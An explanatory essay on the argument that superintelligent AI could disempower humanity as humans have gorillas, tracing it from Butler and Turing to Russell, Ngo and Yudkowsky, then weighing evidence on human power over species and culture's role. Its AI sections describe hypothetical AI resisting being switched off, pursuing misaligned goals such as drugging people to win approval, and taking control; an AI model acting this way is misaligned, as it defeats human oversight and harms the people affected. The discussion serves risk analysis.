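# Human power over other species and the risk from superintelligent AI

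## The argument from humans and animals to machines

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can stay in charge of their own affairs once they share the world with machines far more intelligent than they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival depends on human decisions about forests, mines and hunting, and they have no part in those decisions. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Many AI researchers conclude that a machine with a comparable advantage in intelligence over humans could come to decide what happens to them, even if it did not hate them.

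Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Humans have great power over other species.
2. They have it because of their intelligence.
3. A large enough advantage in intelligence would also give power over humans.
4. AI can reach such an advantage.
5. Such an AI would pursue goals in which human welfare counts for too little.

The conclusion is that if people build a superintelligent AI, which they can still choose not to do, humanity risks permanently losing its say over its own future.

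Zoologists and historians can check the claims that humans have power over other species and that they owe it to intelligence, because these are about animals, including humans, and what has already happened. The argument also claims that AI can gain a large advantage and that its goals would leave too little room for human welfare, but nobody has built the machines these claims describe. The link between the animals and the machines is the claim that a big enough advantage would give AI power over humans too. This would put people on the weaker side of a relation like the one they have with gorillas, a position in which nobody has ever observed them.

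The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone can expect AI to become vastly more capable and powerful than people and still expect it to look after them well. AI with terrible goals would also pose little danger if it were weak.

### The terms

In this argument, intelligence is the ability to predict what will happen and to find actions that achieve a goal, across many kinds of task. A person who needs to cross a river can judge the current, build a raft or persuade someone to lend a boat, and can use the same ability to plan a harvest or a lawsuit. Being more intelligent does not require doing better on every measure. Chimpanzees depend on human tolerance even though they probably have better short-term memory than humans, including for sequences of digits, as Russell notes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

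A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. A single system would qualify if it outdid the best mathematicians at proofs, the best negotiators at bargaining and most other experts at their own work.

Power is the ability to achieve one's aims, even when others resist. A company can clear a forest for a plantation, whatever the orangutans living there do. Control is a narrower form of power, the ability to reliably steer what another being does or what happens to it. A shepherd controls a flock because he decides where it grazes and which ewes breed, whereas an arsonist can kill every deer in a wood without controlling any of them.

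A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers intended or what people want. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), an outline of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example in which people train an AI to win their approval, and it discovers that drugging them until they express happiness works best.

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of a say in its own future, whether or not people survive. People might live long, comfortable lives in a world run by machines, with no way to change how the machines run it. In the oldest version of the argument, humanity ends up in almost exactly this situation.

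### From Butler's letter to Musk's chimpanzees

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand who later became a well-known novelist, wrote to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He suggested that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. Machines, he wrote, were acquiring a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect had been to humans, and in the course of ages humans would become the inferior race. Man would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

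Butler expected life under the machines to be rather pleasant. He wrote that people on the whole treat their livestock kindly (he counted the eating of meat as a net benefit to the animals), and that machines would have good reason to do the same, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He also saw that this reason would disappear if machines ever learned to reproduce without help. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and remarks that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Though his tone is playful, Butler recognized that kind treatment based on dependence lasts only as long as the dependence does, a point that later authors treat at length.

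Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, discussed the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Information Age quotes its best-known sentence: "At some stage, therefore, we should have to expect the machines to take control." Turing mentioned Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872) with approval, according to the article *Mocking AI Panic*. He thought the prospect of such machines was remote but "not astronomically remote". In a passage that Russell quotes, he said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

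The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a comparison with apes to answer the off-switch proposal. In a 2015 talk, he asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals, who certainly had reasons, had never flicked the off switch on humanity. He said humans do have such a switch, and pretended to choke to show it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that collects versions of the argument, quotes his answer that humans are "an intelligent adversary" that anticipates threats and plans around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better. Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) had set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates it with the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible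 by 17.

Russell joined the two ideas. AI Impacts quotes his gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" beside machines of substantially greater intelligence. He doubts the off switch because a machine pursuing any objective will fail at it if someone switches the machine off, so a sufficiently capable one will take steps to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death. Staying in operation is then an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. AI Impacts also quotes an argument by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Russell's argument assumes less, because the machine doesn't need to want dominance at the start, only to have an objective that leaves out what people care about.

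A year later, *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) gave the fullest statement of the argument under another name, the second species argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do the wide range of mental work that people do. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described how AIs could leave humanity as "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". He argued that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future.

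Ngo also ranked his confidence in each claim, conditional on the claims before it. He was most confident that people would build superintelligent AIs, and then that misaligned, autonomous ones would end up in control. He was less confident that their goals would be misaligned by default, and least confident that they would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. So by his ranking, the argument is weaker on what machines would aim at than on what they could do. This is slightly harder to see in the five premises, because the claim that an AI would pursue goals with too little room for human welfare also assumes that it would pursue large-scale goals.

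Yudkowsky and Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, express much less doubt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that intelligence made humans the dominant species and that a greater intelligence would take over that position. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, they think the AI would not have to be far beyond human genius. An AI about as able as a "moderately genius human" could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes about twenty years to produce, and it could think faster and work without rest. Their example from the animal world is the orangutan, whose habitat people destroy because they want the land, even though most people bear orangutans no ill will and would prefer them to thrive.

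By 2026 the comparison had spread well beyond specialists. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, used it in a podcast interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026) reported on the interview shortly before it aired on October 20. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), Musk said that chimpanzees cannot give orders to humans, and that people could hardly expect an AI to obey them if the world's digital intelligence became a million times greater than its biological intelligence. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes him as adding, "I hope the AI is nice to us." He thought that AI might take little interest in controlling people, much as people do not usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest.

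Musk was less reassuring in an earlier interview. He told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that when humans became much smarter than other primates, "it pushed all the other ones into a very ...". The two remarks are hard to reconcile. Hardly anyone wants to command chimpanzees, but people have still taken over their land. Sam Harris makes the same point with his comparison to ants. Musk has since offered a reason for keeping humans around that resembles Butler's. In another podcast, which 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), he called people a safety net for civilization, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. Like Butler's reason, this one would no longer apply once the machines had proved reliable too.

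### Illustration, analogy and cause

Authors use the animals for three different purposes, and an objection that is fatal to one use can leave another untouched.

Writers often use gorillas or chimpanzees only to illustrate what helplessness would be like, as Musk does with his chimpanzees who cannot give orders. The comparison shows what people's position would be if AI became powerful, but it is not evidence that AI will. It does show that being unable to think of a way to lose is no reason to feel safe. A chimpanzee could not have listed rifles and logging roads among the dangers to its species. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that it will beat a human player without foreseeing its moves.

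The comparison has to prove more when it is used as an argument from analogy, and on its own it is weak evidence. The argument is that AI would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas, and gorillas lost any say over their future, so humans probably will too. Each relevant difference between the two cases weakens this inference, and some of the differences are large. Gorillas did not design humans, test them or decide when to release them, as people do with AI. Ngo also writes in his conclusion that it "wasn't just our intelligence that led to human success", but also a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which people would have got nowhere. Whether a machine would have anything like that drive is an open question, and Ngo concedes that his own arguments about AI goals may lean too heavily on likening machines to people. The analogy also generalizes from a single case, since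 only one species has ever come to dominate the planet in this way.

The causal argument is stronger. It asks what produced human power and whether a machine could have more of the same thing. Ngo argues that humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually surpass people at the very tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control". Most differences between gorillas and people, or between people and machines, are irrelevant to this version of the argument. A computer's lack of an ape-like body matters only if it stops the computer from planning, coordinating or getting technology built. Humans choose the machine's training, which affects what it would do with power but is no reason to think it could not get any.

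A critic therefore has to dispute the mechanism, and AI Impacts lists three ways to do so. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is not clear that they have dominated moths in any sense. This is evidence against the idea that each increase in intelligence brings an increase in power. A defender can reply that intelligence starts to bring power only at some threshold, perhaps where language and planned technology become possible. But humans are already past that threshold, so a further increase in intelligence might matter less than crossing it did.

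Calculators are another case of superior ability without power, since they do arithmetic better than anyone. Russell places this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", and it does fail as a proof that AI is harmless. But it shows that those who argue AI is dangerous need to say which abilities matter. Ngo's answer, the abilities people use to keep control, is reasonable but still rather vague.

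The most serious of the three objections is that humans may owe their dominance to culture. Their ability to communicate and to store knowledge in books, tools and institutions may matter much more than what any one person can work out. If so, attributing human power to intelligence is wrong or at least incomplete, and a machine with a better individual mind would not automatically gain the same position. Much would depend on whether the machine could use and extend the same stored knowledge. Another objection is that, although intelligence made humans powerful over animals, the smarter party does not always prevail. Geoffrey Hinton's example is a baby who gets its way with its mother.

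The shortest version of the argument has one premise and a conclusion, which leaves a critic much less to dispute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has elsewhere estimated the probability of the risk, is quoted by AI Impacts as saying that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and "that's scary". He also puts the argument in one sentence: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Carlsmith likes this as an intuition pump, a story meant to make an idea vivid, but says that it is "very far from airtight logic".

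He is right about that. The premise assumes that AIs would be more powerful than humans, which the claims about the source of human power and the reach of AI are supposed to establish. It also leaves out what the AIs would aim at, although how scary they would be depends partly on whether they care about people. The word "species" suggests a creature that arises on its own, but people would build this one and could delay it, shape it or decline to make it. Calling it "scary" doesn't settle what anyone should do either, since a frightened person might build it slowly, build it under guard or refuse to build it.

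An argument with gaps can still deserve attention. Ngo borrows an example from Russell in which people receive a message from space that aliens will land on Earth sometime in the next century. Even if they doubted that the message was genuine and that the aliens were hostile, it would be sensible to put a lot of effort into preparing. But Ngo warns against using this reasoning to argue that AI safety work would be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, because a figure that low would probably mean that the concepts and arguments were confused and needed sorting out first.

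## How much power humans have over other species

Power over other species can include the ability to kill animals, eradicate a chosen species, change habitats, direct animals' lives and breeding, and protect a species or bring it back. Humans are extremely good at killing animals and changing habitats. They direct the lives of a few dozen species in great detail, but they have deliberately eradicated almost no species. This falls short of the godlike power people sometimes attribute to humans, which, taken literally, would let them do what they like with any species and put things right if they changed their minds.

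### What the world's mammals weigh

Biomass, the combined weight of a group's living members, gives a rough idea of how much of the world's food and land the group takes up. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimate that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, wild marine mammals about 40 million, humans 390 million and livestock 630 million. Livestock therefore outweigh wild land mammals by about thirty to one. The world's dogs weigh as much as all its wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

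The figures for humans and livestock come from multiplying head counts by average weights. The human figure uses 7.95 billion people at an average of 50 kilograms, children included. Most wild mammals have no head count. Greenspoon and colleagues found total population figures for only about 6% of land mammal species, mostly in the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of species and their risk of extinction. They used these species to build a statistical model that predicts population density from traits such as body weight, diet and generation time. They then applied the model to some 4,800 other species and multiplied each predicted density by the estimated size of the species' range. The counted species include most of the big animals and so most of the total weight, which limits how much the total depends on the model. The margins of error are still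 wide, at 13 to 38 million tonnes for land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine mammals.

Clark (2023), in *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, still expected "massive" errors. Even the existing population counts often rely on partial surveys, dung counts and guesses, and he doubted that the errors would cancel out in a global total. Santini and two co-authors instead multiplied locally measured densities by each species' range, and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that researchers tend to measure density where animals are plentiful. By Santini's method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by twenty to one. The reply seems right about the kangaroos, but the dispute hardly affects the comparison with farm animals, since even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth of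 the weight of livestock.

Greenspoon's group later extended the estimates back in time in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The Weizmann Institute of Science's press release, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), puts the fall at about 70%, to 60 million tonnes, and adds that the African elephants of 1850 weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today. The early figures rest on limited data, and estimates for the time before people had much effect on animals are even less certain (*Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*).

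These numbers show that people and their animals have taken over most of the resources that support large mammals, and have added many more with fertilizer and fossil fuels. They are less informative about control, because a species can be rare without being under human control. Looking only at mammals also makes human dominance seem greater than it is. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* estimates that insects, spiders and their relatives on land weigh about as much as humans and livestock combined, and nearly all of them are wild.

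### Hunting and the lost giants

People can kill animals in enormous numbers. Industrial whaling did much to reduce the total weight of the world's marine mammals from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million now. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals living in the region's forests in 2000.

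Researchers dispute how far back this destructive power goes. Most of the world's largest land animals died out during the past 50,000 years or so, in what palaeontologists call the late-Quaternary extinctions. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The Americas lost all their elephant relatives and ground sloths, and Australia lost every land species of 50 kilograms or more. Very few mammals weighing 1 to 9 kilograms died out.

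Svenning and colleagues argue that humans were the main cause of the large-animal extinctions. The climate had swung between cold and warm for about a million years without causing similar losses. The timing of the losses also varied by region. In Australia they fell mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued until as late as 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, while in New Zealand they came only about 600 years ago. Where no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the arrival of modern humans. Losses were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for longest. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion by comparing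 countries worldwide, though Svenning was also an author of that paper.

The opposing case is strongest in North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a proxy for human and large-animal numbers. Because each date is uncertain, they generated many sequences of dates that fitted the evidence and ran a regression on each. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, human numbers had no detectable effect on the animals, while animal numbers fell as the climate cooled. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had analysed the same dates with an older method and found that three cases pointed to hunting and five to climate.

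Stewart's result is evidence against the simplest account, in which a fast-growing population of hunters swept across the continent. Svenning and colleagues also reject that account. The result is weaker evidence against hunting in general, because a small, stable human population could still kill more animals each year than a slow-breeding species replaces, and this might not show up as a correlation between human and animal numbers. Cooling in North America also cannot explain the extinctions in New Zealand.

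Direct evidence of hunting is patchy, however, and Australia has no known kill sites. *Australia's First Peoples* finds that a cut on an extinct kangaroo's shinbone from Mammoth Cave, once taken as a sign of butchery, was probably made after the bone had dried out or fossilized. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* says that a handful of well-dated fossils could still shift the Australian debate either way. *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini 2025) likewise describes the role of small hunter-gatherer groups as still debated. The human explanation seems the better one worldwide, mainly because of the timing of the extinctions and their bias towards large animals, but it is much better supported for islands than for Australia or North America.

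If hunters did cause the extinctions, they did it with stone tools, over thousands of years, and almost certainly without meaning to. They could kill a mammoth for meat, but that didn't give them the power to decide the species' fate, and they may never have noticed that it was dying out.

### Wiping out a species on purpose

The clearest cases of humans deliberately eradicating a species are the viruses that caused smallpox and rinderpest, though viruses count as species only in a loose sense. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The virus infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to spot, and the vaccine gave lasting protection, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it until the virus had nobody left to infect. Rinderpest, which killed huge numbers of cattle and buffalo, followed in 2011 after decades of vaccination.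 Wild animals also caught it, but it died out among them once it was gone from cattle. Both campaigns succeeded because people managed the hosts, which were humans or their livestock.

The New World screwworm is a harder case because it is a free-flying insect. The female lays her eggs in an open wound on a warm-blooded animal, and the larvae eat the living flesh. American scientists beat it by breeding flies in factories, sterilizing them with radiation and releasing them in vast numbers. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring. Suppose the wild population would normally grow fivefold in a generation, and sterile males outnumber fertile ones by nine to one. Only a tenth of the matings then produce young, and the population halves. If the releases continue at the same rate, the ratio of sterile to fertile males rises in the next generation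 and the decline speeds up. Poison and shooting tend to become less effective as a population shrinks, because the last few animals are the hardest to find.

The United States eradicated the screwworm in 1966 by this method. Later campaigns drove it south through Mexico and Central America, and a barrier of sterile flies in Panama kept it from returning. An outbreak surged in Panama in 2023 and moved north. FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026) reports that Mexico had recorded more than 29,000 cases since November 2024 by the time the fly reached Texas, and that officials there confirmed the first American case of the outbreak, in a three-week-old calf, on June 3, 2026.

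Screwworm detections fell sharply in August and September, but by the start of November the count had reached 79 animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026). KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) put the count at 191 by November 29, with 104 cases confirmed that month. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization says the causes include more movement of animals, illegal livestock trading and gaps in surveillance. Officials are releasing sterile flies again. The American numbers are still small next to Mexico's. They show that people held the fly back only as long as they kept up the work, and that a lapse in one country can undo a success in another, but not that the technique has stopped working.

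Mosquitoes have a similar history on a larger scale. Health services cleared *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever and dengue, from much of Latin America in the 1950s and 1960s, but it came back when they relaxed their efforts. Other mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. Rats live in almost every large city despite centuries of trapping and poison. Conservation teams have cleared them from some islands, including South Georgia, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters over the whole infested area, which nobody could do in London. Rabbits on the Australian mainland survived even the deliberate release of the myxoma virus in 1950. It killed most of the rabbits it infected at first, but the survivors' descendants became more resistant. Bacteria adapt even faster. Some strains became resistant to penicillin within a few years of its introduction,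 and drug-resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year.

Australia's 1932 campaign against emus is the most famous of these failures and probably the least informative. The army sent a few soldiers with two machine guns to Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered into small groups, a gun jammed, and by the commander's count the soldiers killed only about a thousand. But this was a small, cheap operation that lasted a few weeks. Bounty hunters later killed tens of thousands, and settlers and sealers had already exterminated the smaller emus of Kangaroo Island and King Island in the nineteenth century. Australians could very likely have exterminated the mainland emu too if they had wanted to badly enough to pay for it, whereas people have badly wanted to eliminate malaria mosquitoes for generations and haven't succeeded.

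### Land, breeding and rescue

People can affect whole populations of animals by changing the land they live on, without pursuing them one by one. Livestock production alone occupies over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. Changing the land can even wipe out a species that people have failed to control directly. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust devastated American farms in the 1870s, and bounties and locust-catching machines achieved little against them. By the early 1900s the species had vanished, probably because settlers had ploughed and irrigated the mountain valleys where it bred, without intending to wipe it out. People also create habitats for animals they don't want, such as rats in cities.

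Humans have the most complete power over farm animals. A dairy farmer can decide when a cow conceives, which bull fathers her calf, what she eats and when she dies. This control, in the strict sense of the word, extends to whole species. Svenning and colleagues note that the aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred cattle, survives only in its domesticated form. The same is true of at least one of the two domestic camels. Such control covers only a few dozen animal species, though, and people can lose it even over these. The world's roughly one billion dogs include an uncertain number of feral ones, and wild pigs, many of them descended from farm animals, have spread through much of the Americas.

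People can also rescue species while some animals are left. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's beavers and bison have each increased by more than 16,000% and its grey wolves by more than 1,800%. The percentages are large partly because the starting populations were tiny. Breeding programmes and reintroductions helped, but much of the increase came from greater public tolerance, and most of the rest happened without human help. Mountain gorillas have also increased under intensive protection. The great whales have recovered only very partially, about forty years after governments banned commercial whaling. About 47% of living mammal species that weigh 10 kilograms or more are at least vulnerable to extinction, so people either cannot protect most of these animals or have not tried hard enough. Nobody has yet restored a living population of a species after its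 last member died.

### Large and slow, small and fast

Most of these successes and failures fit a pattern in which humans have the most power over large animals that breed slowly and the least over small ones that breed fast. This is largely because slow breeders take longer to replace their losses. An elephant population grows by 6% or 7% a year at best. If it grows by 6% and hunters then kill a tenth of it, it shrinks by almost 5% a year and halves in about fifteen years. This can happen even if the hunters are few and don't want the elephants gone. If exterminators kill 90% of a rat colony and the survivors can double their numbers every two months, the colony is back to its old size in about seven months. Svenning and colleagues point out that models of hunting that use this relation between body size and breeding predict that the largest species will die out first. The fossil record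 shows the same bias.

Small animals have other advantages. Hunters and surveyors can find elephants from the air, but Clark notes that small, nocturnal and burrowing mammals are so hard to observe that biologists struggle to count them. Species with short generations can also evolve resistance to a poison or drug within years, whereas a whale population would need centuries to adapt to harpoons.

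Size and breeding speed only partly predict how much power people have over a species. Viruses multiply faster than any rat, but people eradicated smallpox because it could live only in human bodies. The Rocky Mountain locust, now extinct, was hugely abundant but depended on a few valleys. A species seems to be safest from people when it can replace its losses quickly and live somewhere people cannot reach or treat.

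Humans can also wipe out a species much more easily than they can control its numbers. They can drive a slow-breeding species extinct by accident, by killing slightly too many animals for long enough. To keep a wild population at the size they want, they have to count it, agree on a target and keep correcting their mistakes indefinitely. They often do this badly. In some places that once had too few deer, for example, people now argue about having too many.

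"Godlike" is therefore the wrong word. It describes a farmer's power over a cow fairly well and partly describes the power to exterminate elephants, but it doesn't fit a species that drove out the screwworm and then let it back in. The premise that humans have great power over other species still holds. People have not brought mosquitoes under control, but the comparison with gorillas requires only that people largely decide whether animals of that kind live or die, and the evidence for this is very strong.

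The comparison depends on which kind of animal humans resemble, and in size and rate of reproduction they resemble large, slow-breeding animals. Palaeontologists usually count an animal as megafauna if it weighs at least 45 kilograms, and the average human, including children, weighs about 50. Women usually have one child at a time, and the child takes nearly twenty years to grow up. Even the fastest-growing national populations have increased by only about 4% a year through births, which is slower than elephant populations can grow.

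Humans do have some of the protections of small animals. There are more than eight billion of them, and they live on every continent and eat almost anything. These are real advantages, but past extinctions suggest they offer limited reassurance. Many of the large animals that went extinct also tolerated a wide range of climates and foods. The passenger pigeon, which bred slowly for a bird and usually laid one egg at a time, numbered in the billions in nineteenth-century North America and was extinct by 1914. Unlike pigeons and mammoths, people can also recognize a threat and organize against it, which may matter more than their biology. But a more capable opponent would not need to control people the way a farmer controls livestock to do them irreversible harm, since hunters probably finished off the mammoths without that kind of control.

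## Whether intelligence is the source of human power

Mammoth hunters had brains about as large as those of people today, but they used stone-tipped spears, while twentieth-century whalers had engine-powered ships and exploding harpoons. Human power over animals grew enormously while the human brain hardly changed. This counts against the premise that intelligence gives humans their great power over other species, at least if intelligence means what one person can work out alone.

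Intelligence is only one proposed source of human power over other species. Another is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until they have far more than any individual could invent. Others are cooperation in very large groups and the human body, with its unusually skilful hands. All of these could be part of the explanation. The argument about AI depends on which of these advantages a machine could share. If humans owe their position to reasoning, a machine that reasons better is an obvious threat to that position, but better reasoning might gain the machine much less if humans owe their position to a long inheritance or to their hands.

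### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two hypotheses. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains make humans better at every kind of mental task, including remembering, learning and planning. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and children use these skills to learn everything else. If the first hypothesis is right, children too young for school should outperform apes on every kind of task, but if the second is right, they should be ahead only on social tasks.

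The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after it had moved, or using a stick to reach one. The other six were about dealing with others. In the social learning task, for example, the participant watched someone solve a problem with no obvious solution and then tried to solve it too. These are the percentages of correct responses that Herrmann and colleagues reported:

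| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, overall | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social, overall | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and about twice as well on the social ones. Only 23% of the children succeeded in using the stick, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so the larger brain had not yet produced an advantage on every kind of task.

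The overall social score depends heavily on the social learning task, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, the three that required a judgment before acting. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans might therefore be special in their ability to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to intelligence in the usual sense.

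The chimpanzees in the comparison were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the tie on physical tasks shows only how humans perform early in life. The social gap may also be smaller than it looks. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked in anticipation at the place where someone wrongly believed an object was hidden, which suggests some grasp of what others believe.

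Later researchers gave the same tests to other animals, and the results make the tests look rather coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either these abilities are widespread or the tests miss much of what distinguishes one species from another. The original experiment is good evidence that a talent for learning from others appears early in human life and sets children apart from apes, but it is much weaker evidence about how much adult reasoning contributes to human power.

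### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is the best-known advocate of the view that humans owe their success to culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that although the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, nobody is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They disagree with psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that humans can live almost anywhere because they can improvise tools and plans by reasoning about cause and effect.

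Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where average winter temperatures are between −25 and −35 °C. To survive there, the Inuit sewed layered clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. To catch a seal, a hunter found its breathing hole under the snow, hung a bit of down over the opening and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. They made bows from driftwood, horn and antler, which are poor materials for bows, so they strengthened them with a web of sinew.

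The British explorer Sir John Franklin set out for the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with two ships, food for three years and a large library. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man eventually died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years and the local name of the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

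The contrast is striking, but the expeditions differed in more than their knowledge of the Arctic. Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed, many of them probably already sick, whereas Amundsen had a crew of six. Even expert seal hunters would have struggled to feed so many people in one place. Franklin's men also had a rich culture, from which they had learned to build and sail ships but not to find seals under the snow. The case shows that intelligent people can die for lack of the right knowledge, but not that a less intelligent animal could have learned what Amundsen learned.

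Lost technologies are better evidence, because they let researchers compare the same people before and after a loss. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland suffered an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Afterwards nobody could make kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears used for fishing. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit remembered these tools and had plenty of fish in the streams, but they could not recreate the tools, and their population fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew again.

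The most famous case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, only a few thousand people lived there, with one of the simplest sets of tools on record. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, and they did neither. Henrich proposed a mathematical explanation in 2004. Suppose all *N* learners in a group try to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner surpasses the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

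−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The skill improves only if the group is large enough to make this positive. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 600 learners. For a harder skill, where α is nine times β, it needs about 4,500. A small, isolated population could therefore slowly lose its difficult skills while keeping its simple ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

Critics, among them the anthropologist Dwight Read and the philosopher Krist Vaesen, doubt this explanation. The Tasmanians may have given up tools they no longer needed. The climate had warmed since the ice age, which made sewn clothing less important, and hunting seals and wallabies may have been a better use of time than fishing. Some of the tools that Tasmanians lacked may have spread on the mainland only after the island was cut off, in which case Tasmanians never had them. The model also assumes that everyone copies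 the most skilled person in the group, while people in small societies often learn mainly from their parents. In comparisons of other societies, population size predicts the variety of tools in some samples, but the harshness of the environment predicts it in others.

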